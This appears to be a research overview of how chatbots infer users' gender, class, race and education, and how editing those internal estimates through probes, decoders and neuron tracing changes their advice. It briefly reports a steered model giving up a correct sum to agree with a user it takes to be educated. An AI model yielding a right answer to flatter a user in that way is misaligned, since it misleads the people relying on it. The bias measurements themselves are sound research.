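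The size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots. One reader tried the egg dispute on Claude Opus 5, which rechecked the sum, kept to $18 and asked the user to show how they got $22. That was a single conversation, and the reader did not steer the model, so we can't tell from it how Opus 5 would respond if someone edited its estimate of the user's education.

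## Testing whether the edit causes the change

Hand-picked pairs of answers show what an edit can do, but not how often it works. In 2024 Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama 2 Chat 13B, using 120 questions, 30 for each of the four user attributes. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the attribute steered to opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 then had to decide which answer suited which user, and could not call them equally suitable. An edit counted as successful if GPT-4 matched the answers to the right users.

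The table shows how often edits with the two kinds of probe succeeded, both as a rate and as a number of questions out of 30.

| User attribute | Control probe | Reading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 (30) | 0.90 (27) |
| Gender | 0.93 (28) | 0.80 (24) |
| Education | 1.00 (30) | 0.87 (26) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 (29) | 0.93 (28) |

If an edit had no effect on how well an answer suited its user, GPT-4 would have an even chance of being right on each question. Of the 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences of right and wrong answers to 30 questions, 466 have at least 28 right, so the chance of scoring that high by luck is about 4 in 10 million. The chance of scoring at least 24, the lowest score in the table, is about 7 in 10,000.

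The test is much less precise about the success rate itself. A score of 28 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 99%, so the two-question difference between age and gender could easily be chance. The evidence that control probes edit better than reading probes is stronger. Control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and reading probes on 105, and a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of probe edited equally well. The results for any single attribute would not be enough to show this difference.

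### What a high score leaves open

The score doesn't measure the size of a change. A chatbot that gave every user the same advice but greeted rich users with "Good day to you, sir/madam" and poor ones with "Hey there!" could score 30 out of 30 on socioeconomic status. Prices are more informative here because they show how much the answer changed.

The score also doesn't measure harm. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that suited the user, and a false answer can suit a stereotype. The two travel answers that disagree about direct flights to Hawaii would count as a success. GPT-4 also had to rely on its own idea of what suits a woman or a poor person, which it probably learned from text similar to Llama 2's training data. A high score may therefore partly reflect stereotypes the two models share.

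Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers should vary with the user. That is a sensible way to test whether an edit works at all, but it means 0.93 is not the rate at which editing gender would change answers in everyday use, where people also ask for synonyms and spreadsheet formulas. The test also had no questions whose answers should stay the same. The 2026 experiment in *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* partly fills that gap, because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on who is asking.

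The forced choice also wouldn't reveal whether an edit to class had shifted the inferred education, since GPT-4 would match the answers to the right users either way. A simple check would be to show GPT-4 the answers steered on class and ask which user had more schooling. If the edit changed only the inferred class, GPT-4 should be right about half the time.

Holmov and colleagues measured this kind of spillover in 2026 by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user before and after each edit. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, gender and trust in AI. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits flipped the model's answer about the target attribute 78% of the time and its answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. The edits therefore affected the target most, but they were not specific to it.

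They also compared their edits with pushes of the same size in random directions, which the 2024 test did not do. Their method compresses the activations into 128 numbers. They trained it so that a second copy of the model that received those numbers but not the conversation would give the same answers about the user. They edited the 128 numbers and, for comparison, added an ordinary mean difference to the full activations. The table shows how often each kind of push flipped the model's answer about the target attribute.

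| Model | Edit to the 128 numbers | Mean difference | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The mean difference flips 38% of Qwen3's answers, but a random push of the same size flips 27% (last column), so most of those flips may come from disturbing the model. In OLMo 3, a stricter, case-by-case comparison did not reliably distinguish the mean difference from random pushes. But Holmov and colleagues edited a single layer, while Chen and colleagues edited ten, so these weak results may not apply to the 2024 edits.

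The forced choice gives some protection against this problem. A random disturbance changes the answers but gives GPT-4 no consistent clue about which one belongs to the woman, so its score should stay near 50%. The protection is weakest for education and age, because an edit that damaged the text in one condition could produce short, clumsy sentences, which GPT-4 might reasonably assign to the user with less schooling or to the child. Steering along random directions and giving GPT-4 the same task would show how much of the perfect score for education could arise this way.

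### From cue to estimate to answer

Even a perfect edit shows only that the model can use a direction. It may still ignore that direction in an ordinary chat, where nobody is pushing on it. The claim that a chatbot treats people differently because of what it infers about them involves a chain with two links:

cue in the chat → internal estimate of the user → answer

A cue can also affect the answer directly. If a user mentions coupons, the chatbot may suggest cheap shops because it has inferred that she is poor, or because coupons and cheap shops often appear together in text.

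Causal mediation analysis can separate the two routes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied it to gender bias in language models, introduces the idea with a drug trial. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. To measure the drug's direct effect, researchers need to separate it from the effect that passes through the aspirin. In a language model, the internal activations correspond to the aspirin.

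In an invented example, a chatbot suggests apartments averaging $3,000 a month, or $2,000 if the user has mentioned coupons, so the total effect of the cue is −$1,000. Researchers then leave out the coupons but set the chatbot's internal estimate to the value the mention would have produced. The average is now $2,300, so the indirect effect, through the estimate, is −$700. When they put the coupons back but hold the estimate at the value it had without them, the average is $2,700, so the direct effect is −$300. The two effects add up to the total here, but they may not if the cue and the estimate interact.

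Ordinary steering skips an important part of this procedure because the researcher chooses the value of the estimate. A steering strength of 8 can push a probe's reading to almost 1, while mentioning coupons might only move it from 0.5 to 0.7. A large effect at 8 shows that changing the estimate changes the answer, but not how much of the difference between real users' answers comes from the estimate.

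In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues measured each link in several open models. To test the first link, they used probes to check how role-played users' attributes changed the model's activations. They also deleted single words from the user's messages and recorded how much the probe's reading changed. To test the second, they compared the models' answers to the 120 requests under the edit with the answers they got when they stated the user's attribute in the chat. They report that the edit had the same effect on the output as stating the attribute.

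This comparison improves on the 2024 test because it gives the edit a benchmark. Telling a chatbot that you are a retired woman is the normal way to make it treat you as one, and an edit with a much larger or smaller effect would be a poor stand-in for a real inference. But the statement and the edit could have the same effect through different mechanisms. The statement might shape the answer mainly through its words, which stay in the conversation for the model to use at every step. One way to check would be to state the attribute and steer against it at the same time. If the edit cancels the statement, most of the statement's influence must pass through the part of the model that the edit changes.

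Chen and colleagues headline their poster "User Model is Causal in All Tested LLMs", but in the abstract they write only that the mediation analysis "suggests" a causal role, and they note that the measurements involve subtle cues and confounding variables. This caution seems right, particularly about the first link, because the probes may detect only wording. Garg's classifier does as well on the user's messages alone as on whole conversations, so the cues are in what the role-played users write.

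A part of a model can represent demographic groups accurately and still be the wrong place to edit. Robbani found one attention head in Mistral 7B, one of 32 parallel units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that represented these groups especially faithfully. Replacing that head's output for one group with its output for another never produced a significant shift in the right direction. Replacing the output of all 32 heads in the same layer worked modestly for groups defined by age and party, with 59% of the model's predictions moving the right way.

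Yan and colleagues compared matched pairs of conversations, with and without cues about the user, and measured how the model's activations differed just before it recommended five films. In all five models, the larger this difference was, the more the recommendations changed when the cues suggested a Black user or a child. Using film plots to measure the change in recommendations, they found correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 for Black users and from 0.39 to 0.71 for children. Cues suggesting a White user did not change the recommendations, and the correlation for those cues never exceeded 0.34.

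The researchers then tried to break the causal link in three of the models by removing the activations' component along the average difference. In Qwen3 8B, in chats with cues for both race and age, this lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by 0.128, or roughly two fewer films in every three lists of five. An equally strong edit along a random direction changed the share by only 0.001. The model also kept most of its general ability, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

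The figure of 0.128 comes from an edit at strength 5, which does more than remove the component. A strength of 1 deletes the component exactly, while a strength of 5 subtracts it five times, so a value of 2 becomes −8, a strong push in the opposite direction. The effect grew steadily with strength. The random control still shows that the direction matters, but the result is weaker evidence of how much the cue relied on that direction than a result from exact deletion would be.

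The edits rarely affected only the target attribute. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, pair of attributes and target. The share of films associated with the target fell significantly in seven, and the share associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those. The best case was Mistral 7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and barely affected race-associated ones. In Qwen3 8B, removing the race direction reduced age-associated films almost as much as race-associated ones. For each combination, they reported results at the edit strength that reduced the target most, which tends to make the edits look more effective than they would at a strength fixed in advance.

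A mention of Kwanzaa is evidence about the user, but it also sets a topic, so a model that then recommends films about Black families may just be staying on the subject. Deleting the direction would reduce those recommendations in either case. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim that the model first infers the user's race. Separating the two explanations would require conversations where the same cue is about someone other than the user, as in Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison between a user who owns a Rolls-Royce and one who knows someone who does.

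### Cancelling the effect of an emoji

A small 2026 experiment combined a cue with an edit that opposes it. The researcher used Llama 3.2 3B, with probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. They started with 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, and changed one feature at a time, such as slang, spelling or an emoji, to make 520 pairs of otherwise identical messages.

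Emojis moved the gender reading more than any other change. The average shift was 0.62 in log-odds (the sum that the sigmoid turns into a probability), against 0.035 for a random edit to the text. In 15% of the relevant messages, a single emoji switched the reading, always from male to female. Few readings could switch the other way because the model's default was strongly male. It gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of male, and "As a mum of three" lowered that only to about 0.5.

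The researcher then looked at the answer to one of these messages, in which the user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight.

| Version | Gender reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Male, 0.88 | Practical advice |
| One emoji added | Female, 0.90 | More about anxiety, with reassurance |
| Emoji kept, activations steered towards male | Male, 0.998 | Anxiety framing gone |

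The third row makes this more informative than a plain edit. An emoji in a message about turbulence could easily make a chatbot more soothing without any guess about gender, because it makes the message sound more emotional. But in the third version, the soothing tone disappeared even though the emoji was still there. At first glance, this suggests that the emoji worked by changing the inferred gender.

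However, the edit did much more than cancel the emoji's effect. The emoji moved the reading about 4.2 towards female in log-odds, and steering moved it back about 8.4, leaving it much more strongly male than it was originally. Steering that far towards male might suppress talk of feelings whatever caused it, so returning the reading to 0.88 would have been a fairer test. The researcher did not report steering equally strongly in a random direction, which might also have removed the reassurance. The message was also unusually responsive, since the emoji moved its reading about seven times as far as average.

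The evidence that the probe's reading shaped the answer comes from a single conversation about turbulence, as the researcher stressed, and a chatbot can word its answer differently each time it responds. The researcher repeated the test of 520 pairs on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and found nearly the same pattern of sensitivities, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original model. Those repeats tested only whether the cue changes the probe's reading, not whether the reading changes the answer.

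## Editing through a trained decoder

The edits covered so far need separate training conversations, directions and a steering strength for each new attribute, such as nationality. An alternative is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this task as LatentQA and call the second model the decoder.

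A decoder turns activations into the probability of an answer, so researchers can also use it to calculate which small changes to the activations would make the answer "Lebanon" more likely. Pan and colleagues used such calculations to adjust the chat model's weights. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, November 2025) applies the idea to user attributes in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, editing the activations and leaving the weights unchanged.

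The decoder starts as a copy of the chat model it will read, because the researchers had earlier found that models have privileged access to their own representations. Its input is a row of question marks, one for each token of the user's message, followed by a question about the user. The researchers replace the question marks' activations with those the chat model computed for the message, so the decoder never receives the message as text. They train the decoder to answer the question correctly.

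### What counts as the right answer

The right answer is what the chat model has inferred, which may not be true of the user. To find it, Choi and colleagues ask the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute and note what it assumes. For example, if the model answers a question about renewing a driver's license by naming an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this assumption the model's revealed belief.

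A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the assumed value from a list that includes "none of the above". The researchers shuffle the options several times and average the judge's probabilities over the shuffles and the answers. Suppose the chatbot twice answers a question about what to wear to a wedding. The first answer suggests a dress, and the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9. The second suggests "something formal", and the judge gives "female" 0.3 and "none of the above" 0.6. The average for "female" is 0.6, so that is the revealed belief.

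The follow-up question can bias the result, though. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. This is close to the test that Viégas and Wattenberg suggested for revealing a chatbot's guess in English. Yet Holmov and colleagues' multiple-choice questions weakly suggested that the same 8B model assumes its average user is a man.

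For real conversations, Choi and colleagues found only two requests that worked, one for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about the user (the box of basic facts beside an article) and one for a made-up obituary. Both worked only for gender and only in the 8B model. The researchers kept a conversation only if both requests pointed to the same gender, which makes the labels more reliable but excludes the users for whom the model's assumption isn't stable.

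### The training data

To train the decoders, Choi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called SynthSys. It covers 80 user attributes, from marital status to how often someone exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Each example pairs a system message that reveals an attribute with a question whose answer should depend on it. In one example, the system message says the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

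They kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value and the system message had made the model more likely to assume that value. The second condition was needed because the model assumes some values by default, such as living in the United States. This left 78,964 of about 399,000 examples for the 8B model and 109,514 of about 422,000 for the 70B model. A stronger model, either o3 or Claude Sonnet 4, rechecked the remaining examples and wrote questions and answers for them. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, so it can't read the answer directly from the system message.

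A decoder trained on attributes that are stated so openly may do worse on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting what the model had inferred, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Holmov and colleagues did not test a LatentQA decoder, which might transfer better because it starts out as a full language model.

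Choi and colleagues tested transfer on PRISM, a collection of real chats with users who had filled in a survey about themselves. The 8B decoder matched the users' actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the chat model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. The 70B decoder did worse, matching the users' gender 47% of the time. That beats the 26% and 6% for two ways of asking the model directly, but is about the same as guessing at random between male and female.

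### Three measures

A decoder's success at predicting a revealed belief doesn't show that it has found what causes the belief, so Choi and colleagues define three measures. Suppose a woman who has been chatting with the model asks what to wear to a formal event.

- Consistency is how often the decoder's answer matches the revealed belief. If the decoder answers "female" and the model recommends a gown, the two are consistent.
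- Control is how often an edit produces the intended behaviour. If researchers edit the activations until the decoder answers "male", the model should now recommend a suit.
- Decoder-control alignment is how often the decoder's answer matches the model's behaviour after an edit, whether or not the edit worked. A decoder that answers "male" while the model still recommends gowns fails on this measure.

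Alignment matters most to someone who wants to rely on the decoder after an edit. It would be especially misleading if the decoder showed a correction that had not changed the chatbot's answers.

### Following the gradient

To change an inferred country from Switzerland to Lebanon, Choi and colleagues have GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit Lebanon, five open-ended and five multiple-choice. They run the questions through the decoder and calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the probability of those answers changes as each activation increases. They then move every activation slightly in the direction that makes the answers more likely, and repeat the process for 20 steps, recalculating the gradient each time. Finally, they put the edited activations back into the chat model and let it answer.

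Adding a probe's direction is a special case of this. A linear probe's gradient points along its weights θ in every conversation, so following it adds a multiple of θ. The decoder is nonlinear, so its gradient depends on the starting activations. Changing the user's inferred country from Switzerland to Lebanon may therefore need a different edit than changing it from Korea to Lebanon.

Choi and colleagues tested these edits on a second synthetic dataset, SelfDescribe, in which people describe themselves without naming the attribute. One person, for example, can't start the day without kimchi stew. Each description ends with a request for a Wikipedia infobox. The tests covered gender, as well as seven pairs of original and target values each for country, occupation and religion, with up to ten descriptions per pair.

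The decoder's answer switched to the target almost immediately, while the chat model's infobox changed more gradually over the 20 steps. The edits worked well for gender and for most of the other pairs, but only with a decoder that read every layer. When the decoder read only layer 15, near the middle of the model, its answer changed much as before, but the chat model's behaviour changed far less. The table compares the versions that Choi and colleagues tried on the 8B model.

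| Decoder | Reading attributes | Steering the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every layer | Good | Good for most pairs |
| Reads layer 15 only | About as good | Poor |
| Reads the keys and values at every layer | About as good | Poor |
| Reads every layer, trained on Pan and colleagues' general data | Nearly perfect on SelfDescribe, slightly worse on SynthSys | Worse |
| Reads every layer, trained on unfiltered examples | Similar or worse | Almost the same |

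Keys and values are the numbers through which later tokens draw information from earlier ones.

Alignment was also better for gender than for the other attributes. The score is calculated by multiplying the decoder's and the chat model's probabilities at each of the 20 steps and averaging the results. If both models give 0.6 to female and 0.4 to male, they agree exactly but can score at most 0.52 at that step. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than disagreement.

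The outfit example illustrates the idea, but the steering test measured the infobox. For gender, the researchers started the infobox themselves and measured the probability that the next word would be the target gender. This is close to asking the model what it has inferred, so the result shows that the edit changed the model's stated assumption, but not that it would change the model's advice. The 2024 test is stronger on this point because GPT-4 matched users to the model's steered answers to everyday questions.

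### Why one layer was enough for reading but not for editing

A decoder can read an attribute from just one place, but to edit the attribute, researchers have to change every copy that the model uses. When the model writes its answer, each new token draws on the user's message at every layer. An edit at layer 15 changes what the later layers receive, but the earlier layers still supply the original activations for "kimchi".

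That can't be the whole explanation, because the decoder that read keys and values failed too. New tokens draw on the message through its keys and values, so editing them at every layer should have worked at least as well. Choi and colleagues report the failure but don't explain it.

Another possibility is that the gradient changes features that the decoder uses but the chat model ignores, because it follows whatever change most affects the decoder's output. Similarly, a tiny change to the pixels can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. This would fit the decoder's output switching long before the chat model's behaviour did, and the poor steering by a decoder trained on general data, which read SelfDescribe almost perfectly. The same problem could affect general-purpose decoders such as those in *Activation Oracles*, which moves beyond narrow uses like describing a model's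 beliefs about its user. Even if such a decoder read many attributes well, it might not be able to edit them.

Steering does not always require editing every layer, since Holmov and colleagues edited only one. They trained their method to write to the model as well as read from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned way of writing did better than a random one on 85 of 86 pairs of attribute values. Choi and colleagues trained their decoder only to read, so its edits are a by-product of that training.

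### A check with individual neurons

A decoder may seem reliable after its own edits only because the researchers chose those edits to change its answer. For an independent check, Choi and colleagues used circuit tracing, which looks for the neurons that contributed most to a particular output. The method, described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, then tests the high-scoring neurons by turning them up or down. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found 257 influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning down a small group associated with Texas made the model name the capitals of other states.

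Choi and colleagues traced the infobox answers in the same way and searched the results by hand. They found 14 neurons that strongly affected whether the model filled in France as the user's country, 26 for India, and 8 for South Korea. They then raised these neurons' activations while the model processed the user's description, in steps from 10% to 90% of the extreme values they reach on ordinary web text.

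Turning up the France neurons made the chat model more likely to fill in France, and the decoder's answer followed reasonably closely. The decoder had not been trained on edits like these or used to choose the neurons. The layer-15 decoder followed the changes as closely as the decoder that read every layer, so an inability to read edited activations probably doesn't explain why it failed at steering.

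The check also helps with a more basic doubt, that a decoder may not be detecting the chat model's inferences at all. The activations for a message about kimchi stew still contain information about its words, so a decoder that is itself a language model could recover the words and make its own guess about the user. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models trained to describe activations often reflect their own knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model they describe. The neuron edits left the message unchanged, so they would not have changed the output of a decoder that relied only on its words.

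However, they don't show what the neurons represent. France might appear in the infobox only as a topic, as with the film recommendations in chats that mention Kwanzaa. Asking for a second infobox, about a friend from Brazil, would help show whether the neurons represent something about the user or only a topic.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) makes it easier to see what a decoder's answer is based on. Its decoder receives only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts for each token, instead of the full activations, and an automated method writes a description of each concept. With enough pretraining, the decoder identified gender and age about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, although neither attribute was in its training questions. The concepts can still be puzzling. For one male user who asked about hormonal imbalances, the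 relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Several different features inside the model could predict its behaviour and change it when edited, so even a decoder that passed every test would not have found the one true representation of the user. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that such a representation is well defined. They trained three copies of each decoder, varying only the order of the examples. Comparing the edits these copies make to the same conversation would show how much the method depends on the particular decoder.

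## Whether the same shifts appear in ordinary conversations

Steering shows what a chatbot does when researchers set its user model to a value they choose. A real user can change the user model only through what she writes, which may never move it as far. *What gives you away*, the 2026 write-up of the emoji experiment, reports figures that allow a rough comparison for gender in Llama 3.2 3B. The phrases "As a dad of three" and "As a mum of three" each moved the probe's reading by about 2.75 in log-odds, in opposite directions. Steering the turbulence question back towards male moved the reading by 8.4, about three times as far as either phrase.

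That extra distance matters because parts of a network can respond to large changes in activations but not to small ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts that are inactive on a model's natural activations but start to influence its behaviour under an intervention. In the made-up model with two activations, an edit with N = 8 raised x·θ from 0.2 to 8.2. Suppose a later neuron makes the suggested cars more expensive, but only when x·θ is above 5. If x·θ never goes above 3 in real conversations, the neuron never affects any user. The steering experiment would still correctly find that the edit makes the suggested cars more expensive.

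Steered prices rose gradually with N in Llama 2 Chat, which is some evidence against a sharp threshold like this one. But the gradual rise also means that a weaker push has a smaller effect.

Real users leave many cues, which together might change a chatbot's responses as much as editing what it has inferred about them. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of cues, such as one for race and one for gender, in otherwise matched conversations. Together, the two cues changed film recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects, so two equally strong cues would have about 1.2 to 1.4 times the effect of one.

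### What a name or a job does to the estimate

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether small hints move a model's internal estimate of its user at all. They trained probes on four open models (Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B), using 2,500 short messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, plus 500 that revealed none of these. Each of the 2,500 also described someone else with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so the probes had to learn whose wealth a message was about and could not rely on the word "rich" alone.

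They then applied the probes to messages that mentioned only a name or a job. In Magistral, a randomly chosen woman's first name gave a more female reading than a randomly chosen man's first name 98.9% of the time. The figure for race was 98.4%, using surnames common among Black or White Americans.

They compared the readings for 50 occupations with US labour statistics. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the model puts the occupations in the same order as the statistics.

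| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

When a user says she works as a nanny, the gender reading moves towards female even if she doesn't mention gender. The class reading follows wages much less closely, except in GPT-OSS.

These figures measure only the order of the scores. Every name typical of Black Americans could score higher than every name typical of White Americans even if the model took all of the users to be White. Something like this seems to happen in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave the model prompts with different cues and asked it to choose "Black", "White" or "Unknown" for the user. The table shows how often it identified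 Black users.

| Cue | Black users identified |
|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4% |
| Question written in African American English | 14.8% |
| First name typical of Black Americans | 5% to 12% |
| Earlier conversation written by a Black user | 0.1% to 1.7% |

Asking a model about its user is an unreliable way to find out what it has inferred, and this test used a different model from the probe study. Still, the two results are consistent if ordinary cues shift the model's estimate a little and only an outright statement changes the category. Steering at full strength resembles an outright statement.

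Probes also do worse on real conversations than on synthetic ones. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on chats by people who had reported their age, gender, education and other traits. The best macro-F1 scores were about 0.7 when the probe had to choose between two equally common options, and about 0.4 when it had to choose among all the options. The control probes for Llama 2 Chat had scored above 0.9 on synthetic conversations.

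Part of that drop may come from the labels. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether the probes recovered users' true attributes, which may differ from what the model inferred. Holmov and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's own inference, and these scored about 0.7 even with up to six options, although they covered a different set of attributes.

### Career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether a shifted estimate changes the answer a user gets, using career advice from GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5. The user asked which of two jobs would suit them better, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female, such as doctor or nurse. The researchers ran each of the 200 pairs five times. The system message mentioned the sport the user plays, in the style of ChatGPT's memory feature. The researchers had chosen the sports using the probes' gender readings.

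GPT-5 picked the male-stereotyped job 82.7% of the time for users with a male-associated sport. The paper reports 62.5% for users with a female-associated sport, but it is unclear what this figure counts. According to the text, it is the share of male-stereotyped jobs, so the gap is about 20 percentage points. The chart's caption refers to the share of stereotypical recommendations, which could mean that 62.5% of these users got the female-stereotyped job. The gap would then be about 45 points.

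Either way, a remembered sport changed a commercial model's career advice. When users wrote "as a man" or "as a woman" instead, GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the requests and asked for more context. A user who saw that refusal could reasonably conclude that the chatbot ignores gender when it gives career advice, but she would be wrong if the sport changes the advice because the model infers gender from it.

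The career test can't establish that a model's inference about its user changes its advice, because nobody edited the inference during the test and outsiders can't read GPT-5's activations. A model might consider a boxer suited to physical work whatever gender it inferred. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the open models along the race direction, the models' guess about where the user's parents came from moved between Nigeria and France. This shows that the direction affects the models' guesses about identity, but not that it affects their advice. The researchers describe the link between representations and behaviour as correlational.

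### Salary advice

The researcher who ran the emoji experiment then compared steered small models with unsteered frontier models. Steering Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B towards higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%, which would turn a suggestion of $60,000 into about $145,000.

The researcher tested the frontier models GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. In stories they wrote about characters with given names, José had an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that each of them earned $4,000 a month. José and Wei also got the same laptop budget. The models took chest symptoms seriously in all 40 answers to users with names such as Greg, Jamal and Maria.

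Those results leave open whether the models had inferred anything about the users. A writer may give a character called José a low income without assuming that every José is poor. So the researcher wrote two longer conversations, one by a user who mentioned Aspen and boarding school and the other by a user who worked double shifts and struggled to heat an apartment. Both users asked the same salary question, and after the model answered, the researcher asked it to estimate the user's current income. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, but its salary advice differed by only 2%, at about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but named "Aspen" and "boarding school" as cues.

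These tests are small, and the only count in the write-up is the 40 medical answers. Gemini gave its income estimates after the advice, so it may have worked them out only when the researcher asked.

The 141% and 2% results come from different models and different methods, so the gap between them does not show that newer models have learned to ignore wealth when they advise on salaries. Neplenbroek and colleagues supply part of the missing evidence, because they tested small models without steering. They placed advice questions after tens of thousands of real conversations and compared the answers that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B gave to different demographic groups.

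| | Researchers edit the estimate | Users' own words |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models | Salary suggestions rise by 141% | The groups furthest apart differ by $342 on average, and by $883 at most |
| Frontier models | No result, because the weights are closed | Users who seem rich and poor differ by about 2% |

On a $100,000 salary, $342 is about a third of 1%, so the smaller models' advice also barely depended on the user's group. The 2% result for Gemini therefore doesn't need an explanation that applies only to frontier models. The gaps were equally small on the yes-or-no questions about medical, legal, political and benefits matters, where at most two answers out of 50 differed between the groups furthest apart.

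The results in the table still aren't directly comparable. Steering changed the inferred wealth, but neither collection of conversations recorded users' income, so Neplenbroek and colleagues could compare groups only by attributes such as age, ethnicity and education. Recommended salaries varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000, than between groups. The topic of the conversation was the best predictor. Luxury travel was associated with higher salary suggestions, while tight budgets and job hunting were associated with lower ones.

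Neplenbroek and colleagues take this as evidence that topics, rather than inferences about the user, drive most of the differences. For wealth, the data don't establish this. Planning luxury holidays is good evidence that someone is rich, so a model that inferred wealth from the topic would produce the same pattern. A regression on the users' true attributes can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't include what the model inferred.

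The reading difficulty of a prompt also changes salary advice. Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's salary suggestions were about $610 higher for users the model labelled Black than for those it labelled White, after controlling for readability and the race the cue was meant to convey. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty added about $126. An earlier conversation made the prompt 4.5 to 5.1 grades harder to read, which adds roughly $570 to $640, about as much as the difference by inferred race.

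### Books, holidays and films

The frontier models adapted more when the question was about taste. A friendly book request with an emoji drew more romance recommendations, while a blunt one drew more science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the model usually described the friendly user as probably a woman. Holiday advice emphasized safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure, surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine, sometimes for similar destinations. The researcher lists gifts, parties and entertainment among the other subjects where the answers shifted more, but gives no effect sizes for any of them. The researcher acknowledges that an emoji can also prompt a light-hearted recommendation without the model guessing the user's gender.

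The researcher hypothesizes that post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to answer users, may have left the stereotypes in place but changed when they can influence an answer. Adjusting salary advice to a user's gender would look like discrimination, while adjusting a book list could pass for personalization.

Another explanation doesn't depend on such a rule. A salary question usually specifies the job, the city and the user's experience, so a guess about the user has little effect on the answer. A request like "Looking for a book recommendation" gives no such details, so a single emoji can change the answer. The career test on GPT-5 favours this explanation. Career advice is a sensitive subject, and the researcher lists it among those where answers hardly changed, yet GPT-5's picks shifted when the only information it had about the user was a sport.

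The same split appears in small models. Yan and colleagues found that film recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of 45 combinations of model and cue, without steering. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the fewest significant differences between groups in medical and legal advice. All of these models have had post-training too, so these results don't refute the hypothesis. Asking a model the same questions before and after its post-training would test it directly.

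### Whether every cue works through the same estimate

If a name, a dialect and an outright statement all acted through one estimate of the user's race, they should shift the answers to the same questions in the same directions, though some cues would shift them more than others. Tonneau and colleagues tested this on 14,440 questions about health, salaries and legal problems, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each question, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the model's answer without a cue, then correlated these changes across cues.

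| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names for the same group | 0.99 |
| Names and outright statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, with the same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The 0.99 shows that random variation can't explain the lower figures. Dialect must change the answers in some way that a name does not, perhaps through reading difficulty.

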